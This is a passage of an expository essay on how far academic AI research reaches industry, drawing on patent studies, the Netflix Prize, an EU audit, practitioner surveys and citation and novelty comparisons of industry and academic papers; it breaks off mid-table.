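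Recommender systems are a third case. GroupLens, a system described in a 1994 paper, helped people find worthwhile articles in online discussion groups. It used the ratings of readers with similar tastes to predict how much someone would like an article, an approach known as collaborative filtering. By the time of the patent study, the paper had 185 citations from patents and 5,771 from researchers. Online shops and film services adopted this approach, and Netflix ran a contest to improve it.

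### The Netflix Prize

In 2006 Netflix, which then rented out DVDs by post, offered $1 million to the first team that could predict its customers' film ratings 10% more accurately than its own system. It released about 100 million ratings, on a scale of one to five stars, for the contestants to work with. The measure was root mean square error, roughly the typical distance between a predicted rating and the real one. Netflix's system scored 0.9525. In 2009 a team called BellKor's Pragmatic Chaos won with 0.8567:

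(0.9525 − 0.8567) / 0.9525 ≈ 10.06%

The winning entry was an ensemble that combined the predictions of hundreds of models. Netflix never used the whole ensemble. Its engineers explained in 2012 that the extra accuracy did not seem to justify the work of building it into their service. Customers had also started streaming films, so Netflix could learn from what they watched, and predicting star ratings mattered less.

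But Netflix did adopt two methods from the entry that won an interim prize in 2007. One was matrix factorisation, which describes each film and each customer with a short list of numbers and predicts a rating from how well the two lists match. The other was a type of neural network called a restricted Boltzmann machine, which Salakhutdinov, Hinton and a colleague in Toronto had adapted to film ratings. Together the two methods reduced the error to about 0.88. That was roughly three quarters of the improvement achieved by the final ensemble, which took two more years and hundreds of models.

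The contest produced usable methods quite early, but its winning entry wasn't usable. Researchers at the telecoms company AT&T were among the winners, so this failure wasn't peculiar to universities. The winners were working towards a fixed score, and the rules didn't reward them for keeping the system simple enough to run.

### Counting from papers and counting from products

It can be true that nobody uses most papers and also that most products rest on papers. In an invented example, a field publishes 10,000 papers in ten years, and companies launch 100 products based on that field's technology. Eighty of the products use ideas from the papers, with five papers behind each one, which makes 80 × 5 = 400 connections between a product and a paper. Good papers get used more than once. If each used paper contributes to two products on average, the 400 connections involve 200 different papers:

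share of papers used = (80 × 5) / (2 × 10,000) = 2%

So 80% of the products rest on published research, and 98% of the papers have contributed to no product. People can use the same data to defend academic research or to criticize it.

Suppose the field now doubles its output to 20,000 papers, while the companies launch the same products using the same 200 papers. The share of papers used falls to 1%, although research is as useful to the companies as before. AI conferences are growing fast, so a falling rate of use would not by itself mean that the research was getting worse. A steady 80% on the product side also would not mean that the additional papers were worth paying for. If each paper costs $50,000, the second 10,000 papers in the example cost $500 million and add no products.

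Some of the unused papers may still have helped, for example by showing that an approach doesn't work or by supplying a step that a later, used paper relied on. In a study summarised by Cao and colleagues, Mohammad Ahmadpoor and Benjamin Jones included such indirect links by following chains of citations across 4.8 million US patents and 32 million papers. Over half of the patents led back to a research paper, typically two to four steps away. Patents directly cite only about 1.5% of scientific papers. The first figure includes indirect links and the second doesn't, so the real gap between the two directions is smaller than it looks, but the figures follow the same pattern as the invented example.

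Selection effects also distort histories of successful products. People write about multi-touch because it succeeded, and seldom about other input devices from the 1980s that failed. Even if most successful projects had a company partner, that wouldn't show that partners help, because the failed projects may have had partners just as often.

In the invented example, suppose 120 of the 200 used papers (60%) had a company co-author. If 5,880 of the 9,800 unused papers (also 60%) had one, co-authorship made no difference. If only 980 of the unused papers had one, companies used 120 of the 1,100 papers with a company co-author (10.9%) and 80 of the other 8,900 (0.9%), so a paper with a company co-author was about twelve times as likely to be used. The list of used papers is the same in both cases. Even the second case would not prove that the companies improved the research, since they may have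 picked the better projects.

The same problem affects a list of 173 notable language and vision models that Liang and colleagues analysed. To get onto the list, a model needed at least 1,000 citations, acceptance by the research community, a state-of-the-art result when it came out, and deployment in large projects. The list is useful for studying who built the leading models, but it can't show how often a state-of-the-art result leads to deployment, because it leaves out record-setting models that nobody deployed. It also leaves out useful models that never set a record.

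### What happens after a grant ends

Public funders are well placed to avoid this problem because they know about every project they paid for, including the failures. The European Court of Auditors' *EU Artificial intelligence ambition* (2024) examined the EU's support for AI, including the research it funded between 2014 and 2022. Much of that research funding came from Horizon 2020, the EU's research programme for 2014 to 2020, run by the European Commission.

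Each project had to plan how to exploit its results, for example by turning them into a product or using them in further research. The Commission monitored these obligations while a project was running, but did not check afterwards whether anyone had carried out its plan. The grant agreements did not require the teams to report this either. As a result, the auditors wrote, the Commission had "no systematic information on the final success of the projects".

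The auditors looked closely at ten finished projects in transport, robotics and the environment. One project they describe developed cybersecurity for self-driving cars between 2019 and 2022, under a call for technology that was already close to use. The plan for exploiting its results grew from about eight pages in the proposal to 47 midway and 117 at the end. The project led to no commercial product, and the Commission had no evidence that anyone had continued the work.

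Another project had a better outcome, at least for the company. A German firm received EU money to adapt its software for AI. The software makes programs run more efficiently on complex hardware. An American company bought the firm in 2021, and the firm then asked to transfer the rights in its technology to the new owner. The EU agency in charge did not object, though the European Court of Auditors judged that the agency had not fully assessed the question. The technology was evidently valuable, but the EU had wanted to build up its own AI industry.

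Ten projects are far too few to estimate a success rate. The Commission would have struggled to calculate one because it had not consistently labelled which Horizon 2020 projects were about AI. Only five of the ten were labelled as AI in its public database. The auditors had to search project titles for terms such as "machine learning" to find AI grants. They also found that the EU had paid for three uncoordinated efforts to classify types of AI.

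AI grants produced fewer patent applications per €10 million than Horizon 2020 grants in general, and fewer than the programme's targets. The auditors took this as a sign that the EU needed more applied AI research. That conclusion is shaky because a team that publishes its code for anyone to use may have no reason to patent it. We can't tell from low patent numbers alone whether companies were ignoring the results or downloading them for free.

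Company involvement did not bring in as much money as the EU had hoped. The Commission set up partnerships in which business associations helped to design its calls for proposals, partly to attract private funding. Yet the EU paid 91% of the cost of projects linked to the robotics partnership and 85% for those linked to the big data partnership, compared with 78% across Horizon 2020. The two partnerships also reported about €4.8 billion of separate private investment, but the auditors could not tell how reliable that figure was because it came from an anonymised survey.

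In its reply, the European Commission (2024) agreed to give teams more help exploiting their results. It promised a questionnaire, between one and four years after a grant ends, about which results teams had used and which they had abandoned. But it refused to label AI spending across the whole EU budget or to set targets specific to AI. It argued that both would add paperwork for grant holders and that AI was changing too fast for such indicators to stay relevant. It was already labelling AI projects within Horizon Europe, the successor to Horizon 2020.

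Member state governments mostly sided with the Commission. The Council of the European Union's *Council conclusions on the European Court of Auditors' Special Report No 08/2024* (2024) supported the questionnaire, but called for more effort on exploiting results "rather than increasing the monitoring burden on beneficiaries". That is understandable, given the 117-page plan that led to no product. However, finding out what happened need not involve much paperwork. The follow-up of 109 medical models used citation searches and a short survey, and a funder could do the same for a random sample of its grants. Without some follow-up, the EU also can't tell which kinds of help with exploiting results are working.

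According to the European Commission's *Annual Report on Research and Technological Development Activities of the European Union* (2026), only 2,664 of Horizon Europe's 19,456 projects across all fields, not just AI, had closed by early January 2026, or 14%. The Commission therefore gave only short-term indicators, including 18,478 peer-reviewed papers and 94 non-confidential patent applications. It published no answers from the questionnaire.

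When the answers come in, a "yes" will be more informative than a "no", because the questionnaire covers only the first four years after publication. Papers from general AI conferences were 17 years old on average when a patent cited them. The Toronto tablet, published in 1985, would have counted as unused in 1989.

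## What practitioners and researchers report

Patents and grant records can show that someone used a piece of research, but they seldom show why others didn't. The simplest way to find out is to ask engineers, who know which methods they tried and why they gave up on them, but rarely write this down. They know much less about how common their experience is, or whether their product would have been worse without the research. Interviews are therefore better for finding obstacles than for measuring how often they matter.

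### How engineers rate published papers

Practitioners do not always share Wagstaff's low view of academic work. Lo, Nagappan and Zimmermann (2015), in *How Practitioners Perceive the Relevance of Software Engineering Research*, asked Microsoft staff about software engineering, a neighbouring field that also publishes heavily at conferences. They summarised 571 papers in a few sentences each and invited 3,000 randomly chosen employees in technical jobs to rate them. The 512 people who replied each received 40 randomly chosen summaries and could rate each idea as essential, worthwhile, unimportant or unwise, or answer "I don't understand".

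Excluding "I don't understand" answers, 71% of ratings were positive, including 20% that called the idea essential. "I don't understand" made up 15% of all answers, so the positive share of all answers was about 60% (0.71 × 0.85). Only about 3% of ratings were "unwise". Among the most experienced quarter of the staff, 64% of ratings were positive, compared with 75% among the least experienced.

Citation counts did not predict which research the engineers valued. For the oldest papers, which had had time to collect citations, the correlation between citations and "essential" ratings was −0.07, practically zero. One heavily cited paper used records of faults in one software project to predict faults in another. The engineers gave their highest rating to a tool that warns programmers early when their changes conflict with a colleague's.

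Engineers who called an idea unwise often doubted that it would work on large systems, or thought it would cost more to maintain than it saved. One objected that a method relied on design documents that most teams no longer write.

The survey weakens the complaint that academics choose irrelevant problems, at least in this field. It is weak evidence about their solutions, because the engineers judged a short summary and could not tell whether the method beat a fair baseline. Lo and colleagues deliberately didn't ask whether people would adopt an idea, since that depends on much besides the research. Only 17% of those invited replied, and they all worked at one company, as did two of the three researchers. Carver, Dieste and colleagues (2016), in *How practitioners perceive the relevance of ESEM research*, repeated the survey for another software engineering conference and also found that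 practitioners generally considered its papers relevant. Both surveys are about ten years old, and neither was about AI.

### What builders of AI agents use

An AI agent is a system in which a language model carries out a task over several steps, using tools such as a search engine or a company database. Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Agents in Production*, interviewed 20 teams whose agents already had users and surveyed 306 practitioners, 86 of whom had a system in regular or pilot use. The teams mostly passed over techniques that are popular in research:

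| Research topic | What the teams did | Reasons they gave |
|---|---|---|
| Training a model further | 14 of 20 teams used models as sold | It takes a lot of work, and a new version of the model means doing it again |
| Agents that plan for themselves | 16 of 20 teams fixed the order of tasks in advance | A fixed order is easier to control and check |
| Software that improves prompts, the written instructions to a model | 9% of surveyed systems used it | Engineers wanted instructions they could understand and change quickly |
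| Benchmarks | 15 of 20 teams used none | There is little public data, and clients' needs differ |
| Faster responses | 66% of surveyed systems could take minutes or longer | The agent was still much faster than staff |

Only one of the 20 teams used a model that it had trained with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results. But seventeen teams used this research indirectly, because they built on closed models, such as Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's o3, that had already been trained with reinforcement learning. Another team wrote its own version of ReAct, a published method in which a model alternates between reasoning and using tools. A technique can matter a great deal in practice even if few product teams apply it themselves. For an academic, though, it makes a difference whether a method has thousands of possible users or only the handful of companies that train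 leading models.

The percentages are less reliable than they look. In the survey, 74% of systems relied on people to check the agent's work, but only 31 respondents answered that question. Pan and colleagues recruited partly through their own professional networks and studied only systems that had reached users. If failed projects used equally simple methods, simplicity doesn't explain why the others succeeded. Of the practitioners who had compared an agent with an alternative, 83% preferred the agent, but they had chosen to build one, so that preference is to be expected.

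The interviews and survey ended in November 2025. In the survey, 68% of the systems took at most ten steps before a person stepped in. Teams have probably loosened such limits since then, because agents have become much more capable. The trouble with retraining may last longer, because it comes from how often companies replace their models.

### Papers that an energy company couldn't use

Arenko, a British company that uses algorithms to run flexible equipment in the electricity market, wanted to use academic forecasting methods but struggled to reproduce them. That difficulty led Energy Systems Catapult, a not-for-profit innovation centre, to interview more than 30 people from universities and industry, according to Climate Change AI's *Bridging the Gap Between Academia and Industry In The Energy Sector*. Arenko's data scientists also read highly cited papers on predicting electricity prices,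 looking for anything they could use.

The results described in *Accessible and Reproducible Research* (Haben and Hinton, 2022) were poor. None of the papers supplied its data, and only one supplied any code. About half had no simple baseline. Only one investigated which part of its method had produced the improvement, so a company reading the others could not tell whether to copy the model, the extra data or the data cleaning.

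Some of the forecasts could never have worked in real time. Several papers were about predicting Britain's imbalance price, which firms pay when they use or supply a different amount of electricity from what they had agreed. The price is set for each half hour, and the best predictor in these papers was the price for the previous half hour. But that price comes out an hour after its period ends. At 2 p.m., a trader who wants to forecast the next half hour needs the price for 1.30 to 2 p.m., which won't appear until 3 p.m. The problem is easy to miss in a historical table, where the two prices sit in neighbouring rows. An electricity trader would spot this form of data leakage at once, but rerunning the papers' code would not reveal it.

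Interviewees also complained that papers sat behind paywalls or used needlessly difficult language, and that reviewers rejected useful work because it wasn't novel or complex enough. They said companies wanted results in months, whereas academic projects took years and often drifted towards theory. In their main report in *Data Science*, Haben and Hinton (2022) add that nobody properly tracks the benefits to industry. Academics and their partners report their own impact, sometimes with only a letter of support as evidence.

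Hinton worked for Arenko, so the review gives a customer's view of the research, but readers can easily check whether a paper comes with code. Universities are also only partly at fault, because energy companies hold much of the data. Haben and Hinton cite an earlier review of local electricity demand forecasting, in which fewer than 24% of papers had results on open data, and 42% of those used data from a single project. Missing code is probably less of an obstacle now than in 2022, since language models can write a program from a clear description, though they can't recover a step that the paper leaves out.

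### Joint projects that worked and failed

Working together from the start ought to prevent some of these problems. Marijan and Sen (2024), in *Industry-academia research collaboration and knowledge co-creation*, studied three collaborations they had taken part in, covering 14 years in total. The longest was an eight-year programme in which Simula Research Laboratory, a Norwegian institute, worked with companies and public bodies on software testing. Marijan and Sen took notes at meetings, interviewed 45 people, and listed 14 "patterns" that helped and 14 "anti-patterns" that did harm.

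Their clearest success was with ABB, which makes industrial robots and wanted to spend less on testing the software that controls them. Simula's researchers spent a lot of time at ABB working beside its engineers. One ABB employee took partial leave to do a doctorate under a Simula researcher. He published at academic conferences and in journals, and helped get ABB to agree to use the research tools on its painting robots. He understood what both sides wanted and had a reason to care about both.

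The first prototype that Simula built for Cisco's video-conferencing systems went unused. Marijan and Sen attribute this to "not invented here", an anti-pattern in which the two sides agree on what they need and work apart for months, and the company then distrusts what the researchers built. Another reason was that the prototype didn't fit Cisco's testing software. The researchers made a similar mistake with another tool, TITAN, which they designed as a standalone program when Cisco wanted a service. More frequent meetings might have caught both problems. The partnership survived, and TITAN eventually reduced the amount of testing that Cisco did by hand.

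Norwegian Customs left its project with Simula partway through, even though its staff used one of Simula's programs in their daily work and a manager there praised the program's impact. The agency left because its strategy no longer matched the project's goals.

Marijan and Sen also recommend that every partner have something to lose. In the Norwegian programme, each partner had to commit at least one person-year of work a year. Sweetzpot, a start-up in the second collaboration, found that partners who borrowed its breathing sensors for free did not always have a plan for using them. Once it charged for the sensors, it could see who was serious. That may be mostly a selection effect, since a price can deter half-hearted partners without making anyone more committed.

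In another joint project, between Polytechnique Montréal and the software company SAP, close contact led to a simple method (Rahman, Rivera and colleagues, 2019, *Machine Learning Software Engineering in Practice*). The partners wanted to correct errors in shops' sales records, which staff had been fixing by hand. They worked in six 30-day stages with daily updates. For most types of error they had at most a few hundred corrected examples, too few for a neural network, so they chose older and simpler models. For errors in the type of payment, the model's first suggestion was right 76% of the time, and the right answer was among its top five 93% of the time.

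These accounts come from people who helped run the projects, and Sen also worked for Sweetzpot. Marijan and Sen believe following their patterns makes success more likely, but they didn't compare their projects with any that ignored the advice. Their explanations are plausible and often specific enough to act on, but case studies can't establish much more than that.

### The dispute over academic AI safety research

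Researchers disagree more sharply about what academia contributes to AI safety, which aims to keep advanced AI systems under control. AI companies and non-profits do much of this research. Many of the non-profits get their money from donors in effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with limited resources.

*The role of academia in AI Safety*, a forum post, argues that more AI safety work should go through universities and peer review. It says that writing papers forces people to offer concrete solutions to concrete problems when they might otherwise stay with vague ideas, and that universities provide mentors. Critics replied in the comments that the need to publish pushes researchers to pick quick subproblems they can work on with current systems and neglect the central difficulty. The cassava student faced the same pressure.

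One critic said that researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic had made a disproportionate share of the progress in mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a neural network works internally, even though the problem was well defined. The author answered that academics had developed SHAP and LIME, two widely used methods for explaining a model's predictions.

Another commenter suggested that the safety community define problems as clearly as ImageNet did for image recognition, and leave academics to solve them. But nobody yet agrees on how to frame the main problem, and finding a simpler version that keeps the hard part may be most of the work.

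*The academic contribution to AI safety seems large* (2020) tried to put a number on what universities were already doing. Its author, a doctoral student, started with an estimated 84,000 to 103,000 academics working on AI and calculated what share of their work was relevant to safety:

SR = (C × CS × SL) + (S × SL)

C is the share of AI work that makes systems more capable, and S is the share on short-term safety. CS is the share of capability work that also helps short-term safety, and SL is the share of short-term safety work that also helps with the long-term problem of controlling very advanced AI. Multiplying SR by the size of the field gives a number of researchers. The author then cut their contribution by 80%, assuming that work aimed at something else is worth much less than work aimed directly at the problem.

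In an invented example, the field has 90,000 people, C is 80%, S is 5%, and CS and SL are both 10%:

SR = (0.8 × 0.1 × 0.1) + (0.05 × 0.1) = 0.013

90,000 × 0.013 = 1,170 researchers

1,170 × 0.2 = 234 after the discount

The post cites a review of 2019 safety research that covered about 110 researchers, mostly in or near the effective altruism community. With these inputs, academia would be contributing about twice as much as those researchers. But SL appears in both halves of the formula, so lowering it to 1% would shrink academia's figure from 234 to 23 and reverse the conclusion. Nobody had measured SL, and it could be close to zero if the most advanced systems turn out to work very differently from current ones.

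The discount is just as uncertain. One commenter guessed that the safety community did about 70% of the valuable work. If its 110 researchers did that much, academia's 30% would equal the work of about 47 such researchers, and reducing 1,170 to 47 takes a discount of 96%. The commenter also noted that the post listed nine academic contributions from two decades, yet its author rated two recent pieces of the safety community's work above them. The author replied that the nine were only examples. Another critic compared the argument to saying that animal welfare is not neglected because so many academics study animals.

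The author called the estimate a cautious lower bound because it left out academics' influence on students and policy, but also warned readers not to trust the model's average results. The headcounts are long out of date. The formula still helps locate the disagreement, which is mostly about how much ordinary AI research contributes to solving a problem it isn't aimed at.

Leaving academia has drawbacks as well. In Transformer's interview-based article *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, researchers describe a small community whose funders, companies and non-profits share staff and friendships. Some language researchers complained that newcomers to mechanistic interpretability kept rediscovering existing methods because they ignored mainstream conferences. David Krueger, an AI professor in Montreal, collected safety researchers' reasons for not publishing at those conferences. They said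 that everyone they wanted to talk to already worked with them, that they didn't know how to write such papers, or that they were too busy.

The best argument for bypassing academic conferences is speed. The head of one safety non-profit said that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which is a very long time at the pace of AI development. However, a former OpenAI employee described a huge internal review process in which policy, communications and legal staff searched papers for anything unflattering. Researchers avoided some projects altogether because they expected this review. Companies can therefore distort which topics researchers choose, much as conferences do, though for different reasons.

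Transformer's main funder, Coefficient Giving, is one of the largest donors in the community that the article criticises, which makes the criticism a little more credible. But interviews can't show that insular groups produce worse research. Counting the topics in safety papers could at least test whether these groups have narrower interests, and having outsiders rerun their experiments could test the quality of their work.

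### Should scholars follow the companies?

A related dispute reached human-computer interaction in October 2026, when Meredith Ringel Morris of Google DeepMind gave the keynote at CSCW, a conference on how people work together through computers. According to *Industrial Illusions*, a critical reply by Prochaska (2026), Morris argued that scholars should adapt to a future in which AI companies lead the research, or be left behind. Her suggested topics included relationships between people and AI, and AI systems that direct human workers. Prochaska found the topics worthwhile but heard an implied threat in the argument.

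Prochaska asks what scholars would get in return. Technology companies used to sponsor these conferences generously and hire people at them, but jobs have become scarce and Microsoft has closed a well-known social media research group. Google gave CSCW between $5,000 and $10,000 in 2026. In the economic model of Aghion and colleagues, firms must pay scientists extra for the right to direct them. Prochaska essentially objects that the companies want that right without paying for it.

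Prochaska also compared CSCW with CHI, a larger conference in the same field, which received $50,000 from Google:

| Conference | Papers focused on AI, 2023 | Papers focused on AI, 2026 | Critical share of AI papers, 2023 | Critical share of AI papers, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CHI | 19% | 42% | 7% | 13% |
| CSCW | 19% | 31% | 24% | 24% |

Prochaska concludes that companies care less about getting more AI research than about getting research that accepts their assumptions. The figures support this only in part. CSCW remained the more critical conference, but critical AI papers rose from about 1.3% of CHI's programme (0.19 × 0.07) to 5.5% (0.42 × 0.13) despite Google's sponsorship. The share of other AI papers also doubled, from about 18% to 37%. Prochaska had an AI system sort the papers by title and abstract and calls the results very rough. Even exact counts could not show what the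 sponsorship changed, because the two conferences differ in size and subject.

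## How papers with industry authors or funding differ

Interviews cover only a few projects, and the people who agree to talk may not be typical. Researchers can compare tens of thousands of published papers with and without company involvement, because nearly all papers name their authors' employers and many name their funders. They usually compare how often other researchers cite the papers and how unusual the ideas look, because it is much harder to find out whether anyone outside research used those ideas.

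### Sorting papers by employer or by funder

Most studies sort papers by affiliation, the employer printed with each author's name. Others look for companies among the funders that authors thank in their acknowledgments. The two methods can classify the same paper differently. Suppose a seed firm's engineer helps write the cassava paper while a public grant pays the student. The paper has industry involvement by affiliation but not by funding, because authors don't normally thank a firm for paying its own engineer. If the firm instead gives the professor $50,000 and none of its staff become authors, the paper has industry involvement only by funding.

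Counting papers by author affiliation gives a higher figure for industry involvement than counting them by funding. In natural language processing, *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024* (2025) found at least one industry author on 27.65% of papers, while Gnewuch and Ruas found company funding for 11% of papers at two leading conferences in the field between 2018 and 2022. The different years and venues may explain some of the gap. Gnewuch and Ruas also consider their figure a lower bound, because some authors forget to name a funder, and free data or computing power may not be reported as funding.

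The share of papers written entirely by industry authors also depends on how a study classifies authors and which venues it covers. It was 2.68% in *Conflicts of Interest* but 7.9% in *Exploring Novelty Differences between Industry and Academia* (Zhao, Zhao and Zhang, 2026), a study of 17,783 language-processing papers by a different team from the one at Tencent. The share of papers with any industry author was almost the same, at 28.5%. The second study used only the first employer each author listed, so it counted a professor who listed a company first and a university second as a company researcher. It also covered only three leading conferences, while *Conflicts of Interest* included workshops, where industry papers are rarer.

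*Who should I Collaborate with?* (Abuwala, Zhang and Wang, 2023) uses the label "hybrid" for papers that universities and companies wrote together, but also for papers with authors from government laboratories or think tanks. A paper by two public institutes could therefore count as hybrid even if no company was involved.

### How common collaboration is

*Investigating Industry-Academia Collaboration in Artificial Intelligence* (Yamauchi and Katsurai, 2024) found that 1,919 of 20,549 papers (9.3%) from AAAI and IJCAI, two general AI conferences, had both academic and company authors between 2010 and 2023. The share rose from about 2017, peaked around 2020 and then fell. Yamauchi and Katsurai took the authors' employers directly from the papers because databases often miss conference papers or omit employers. Software classified most of the employers, and four people spent about 35 hours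 on the doubtful ones.

Since 2012, roughly 80% of the joint papers have had an academic as first author. In AI, the first author is usually the person who contributed most to writing the paper. The most active companies were Microsoft, particularly its research laboratory in Beijing, and Alibaba. Eight of the ten most active academic institutions were Chinese. A count at other conferences could give quite different results.

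Company participation also varies by subject. According to *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields* (2026), companies have consistently taken part in 40–60% of papers on web search and information retrieval, whereas their share of machine learning papers fell to 11.4% in 2020–2024. Search engines and online shops hold most of the data that retrieval researchers need, which may explain some of the difference. Comparisons of company and university papers that don't account for subject will therefore partly reflect differences between fields, such as search and machine learning theory.

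Maganur and Kejriwal (2026), in *Structural shifts in institutional participation and collaboration*, asked whether collaboration is more or less common than chance would produce. They used AI preprints, papers that authors post online before or without peer review, from 2021 to 2025. In every major subfield, academics and company researchers wrote together less often than they would if authors had teamed up at random. This is a very demanding comparison. If 80% of authors were academics and every paper had five authors, random teams would be mixed in

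1 − 0.8⁵ − 0.2⁵ ≈ 67%

of cases. Nobody picks co-authors this way, since most people work with colleagues and students from their own institution. A rate below chance is therefore what one would expect even if nothing discouraged collaboration.

### Which teams other researchers cite

The most detailed comparison by affiliation comes from Liang and colleagues, who sorted AI conference papers from 1995 to 2020 into those by academic, company and mixed teams. They called a paper highly cited if its citations over five years put it in the top 10% of AI papers from its year. Company teams' papers from 2015 were 74% more likely to be highly cited than academic teams' papers, but most company papers still weren't highly cited. For example, if 9% of academic papers were highly cited, about 16% of company papers would be.

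Mixed teams did best, but they also had the advantages of being larger and having better-established senior members. A researcher's h-index is the largest number *h* such that they have *h* papers with at least *h* citations each. Senior authors had an average h-index of 31.7 in mixed teams, compared with 23.3 in academic teams and 22.9 in company teams. Famous researchers may attract citations whoever their co-authors are.

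Liang and colleagues therefore fitted a statistical model that allowed for team size, the authors' experience and h-index, the subfield and the year of publication. The model predicts the logarithm of a paper's citations after three years. Assuming natural logarithms, its estimates convert to these differences in citations:

| Comparison | Before adjustment | After adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| Mixed teams over academic teams | 63% | 39% |
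| Mixed teams over company teams | 25% | 15% |
| Company teams over academic teams | 30% | 20% |

The paper's tables and discussion show that the advantage of mixed teams shrinks but doesn't disappear after controlling for team size and field, although the paper says at one point that it "goes away." The abstract mentions the advantage but not the reduction. The remaining advantage could still come from factors the model leaves out, such as computing budgets or the choice of fashionable topics within a subfield.

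Liang and colleagues also divided mixed teams by the employers of the first and last authors, who usually lead the work. Papers with company researchers in both positions were the most likely to be highly cited, and those with academics in both positions were the least likely. If collaboration itself brought the citations, academic-led teams should have gained from it too. The pattern suggests that who leads the project, or which kinds of project companies choose to lead, matters more than collaboration itself.

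A few highly cited papers can also account for a group's higher average. *Eleven Years of BRACIS* (2026) examined Brazil's main conference on intelligent systems. Among papers at least three years old, the 40 with an industry author averaged 30.0 citations and the other 654 averaged 7.5. But the median was four in both groups, so a handful of highly cited papers produced the whole difference in averages, and a typical paper did no better with an industry author.

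Abuwala and colleagues found a similar pattern in about 13,000 language-processing papers from 2012 to 2020, using citations over three years:

| Citations | Academic | Industry | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 3 | 88.3% | 86.1% | 90.7% |
| At least 10 | 54.8% | 56.8% | 62.6% |
| At least 50 | 9.6% | 15.4% | 14.0% |
| At least 100 | 2.9% | 6.9% | 4.1% |

Academic and industry papers were about equally likely to reach ten citations, but industry papers were more than twice as likely to reach 100. Company affiliation therefore helps predict which papers will be the most successful, but it is a poor guide to how an ordinary paper will do.

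The contrast is greatest for leading models. Liang and colleagues used a list of 173 notable models, in which companies produced 25 of the models from 2022 and academic teams produced two. They call the listed models state-of-the-art, but they describe the selection criteria inconsistently. In the results section, they suggest that a model had to meet all four criteria, including 1,000 citations and a record score, but in the methods section they say that one was enough. If one was enough, some models may be on the list only because researchers cited them often, and the count isn't independent evidence of quality. Companies still led in 2025, when industry produced over 90% of notable models, according to a United Nations University (UNU) summary of Stanford University's 2026 AI Index.

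### Papers that companies paid for

Gnewuch and Ruas sorted papers by funding, using a publication database that extracts funders' names from acknowledgments. The citation data contained 78,333 funder names. One person checked those that appeared at least ten times, and software compared the rest with the companies already found. They counted any funder that was neither public nor non-profit as industry, although their title refers to "Big Tech". NeurIPS was missing from the database, so they substituted another conference.

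Of the 49,811 conference papers, they report that 12% of those with company funding had high citation impact, compared with 4% of those with other funding and 2% of those with none. These percentages come from the h5-index, which applies the idea of an h-index to all of a group's papers from five years. Company-funded papers had an h5-index of 570, meaning that 570 of them had at least 570 citations each. Dividing by the number of papers gives the percentage:

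570 / 4,801 ≈ 12%

| Funding | Papers | h5-index | h5-index / papers | Median citations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company | 4,801 | 570 | 12% | 86 |
| Public or non-profit | 25,190 | 893 | 4% | 44 |
| None found | 19,820 | 380 | 2% | 10 |

This calculation sets a different threshold for each group. A publicly funded paper needed 893 citations to count as highly cited, while an unfunded one needed only 380. The calculation also favours small groups. If a group has 100 papers, ten with 12 citations each and 90 with one, its h-index is 10, or 10% of its papers. A group of 1,000 papers with the same mix has 100 papers with 12 citations and 900 with one. Its h-index is only 12, because no paper has more than 12 citations, and its percentage is 1.2%. The smaller group therefore appears to do about eight times better, even though the papers in both groups are equally well cited.

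Medians avoid this problem, and the median company-funded paper still had about twice as many citations as the median publicly funded one. But funding explains very little of the variation in citations. Gnewuch and Ruas report a correlation of 0.133 and interpret it as 13.3% of the variation, although the share explained is the square of the correlation, which is under 2%.

They also found that the share of citations going to company-funded papers was two percentage points higher among company-funded authors than the average for company-funded, publicly funded and unfunded authors. They describe this as growing insularity, but publicly funded and unfunded authors favoured papers of their own type even more strongly. The result gives little support to the title's claim that company-funded papers show "greater insularity".

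Company-funded papers also cite slightly newer work. The works they cite were 4.79 years old on average, compared with 4.92 years for publicly funded papers and a little over five years for unfunded ones. The gap between company-funded and publicly funded papers is about seven weeks, which can be statistically reliable with so many papers but would be hard to notice when reading them. It may also have little to do with funding, since fast-moving subjects have newer literature and may attract more company money.

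### Measuring novelty

If citations favour companies, measures of novelty tend to favour universities. The measure that Liang and colleagues used, atypicality, treats a paper as novel if it cites an unusual combination of sources. For every pair of journals or conferences in a paper's reference list, they compared how often papers cited that pair with how often it would come up if citations were random:

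z = (observed count − average random count) / standard deviation of the random counts

Suppose the cassava paper cites two computer vision conferences that 900 papers cite together. Random citation would give an average of 300 with a standard deviation of 50, so this pair has a z-score of 12, which is very conventional. The paper also cites a vision conference alongside a plant disease journal. Forty papers cite that pair, compared with a random average of 100 and a standard deviation of 20, so its z-score is −3. A paper's conventionality is the median z-score of its pairs, and its atypicality is the z-score at the 10th percentile, which reflects its most unusual pairs. A paper can therefore be conventional overall and still contain a few unusual combinations.

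Liang and colleagues reversed the sign of the atypicality score so that higher values mean more novelty. In 2020, median atypicality was 2.8 times higher for academic teams than for company teams. That ratio is hard to interpret because scores can be negative or positive, and it doesn't mean that academics made 2.8 times as many unusual combinations. After the same kind of adjustment as for citations, academic teams still scored highest, at 9.5 points above the overall average, compared with 2.0 above for mixed teams and 11.5 below for company teams. Subfield made a bigger difference than employer, with robotics and language processing 46 points apart, more than twice the gap between academic and company teams.

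The measure also does not reliably distinguish a new idea from an old method applied to a new subject. The ten most atypical papers in the study included a crop recommender system built on Inception V3 (an existing image network), a model for predicting water levels or flows, and an article on software malpractice law. Some of these may be excellent, but they score highly because few AI papers cite agriculture, hydrology or law. The cassava paper would also score higher for this reason, even if its model were standard. Some of the academic lead may therefore come from the applied work that Wagstaff wanted more of, rather than from new methods.

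Company papers scored better on a different measure, disruption. A paper is disruptive if later papers cite it without citing the older work it built on. The index runs from −1 to 1, and the average for company teams was 42% higher than for academic teams. The most disruptive papers included those that introduced the transformer, PyTorch and Adam, the optimizer that AdamW is based on. People who use a tool often cite it but not its predecessors, so a high score partly reflects how convenient the tool is.

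*Innovation by Displacement* (2025) found, across 41 million papers from all of science, that papers with more unusual references tend to be less disruptive. The same was true when authors changed the references between versions of one paper. So it isn't surprising that one sector leads on atypicality and the other on disruption.

### A second measure, with patents

Zhao and colleagues measured novelty from the text, which let them compare papers with patents. They extracted the methods, tools, datasets and performance measures that each document mentions. A language model then turned each term into a list of numbers, so that terms with similar meanings had similar lists. The distance between two terms is

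D = 1 − cosine similarity

where the cosine similarity is 1 for lists that point in the same direction. They called the most distant 10% of pairs novel, and a document's score was the share of its pairs in that group.

Their abstract reports that academia is more novel, "particularly evident in patents". For papers there is hardly any difference:

| Authors or applicants | Average score, papers | Average score, patents |
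|---|---|---|
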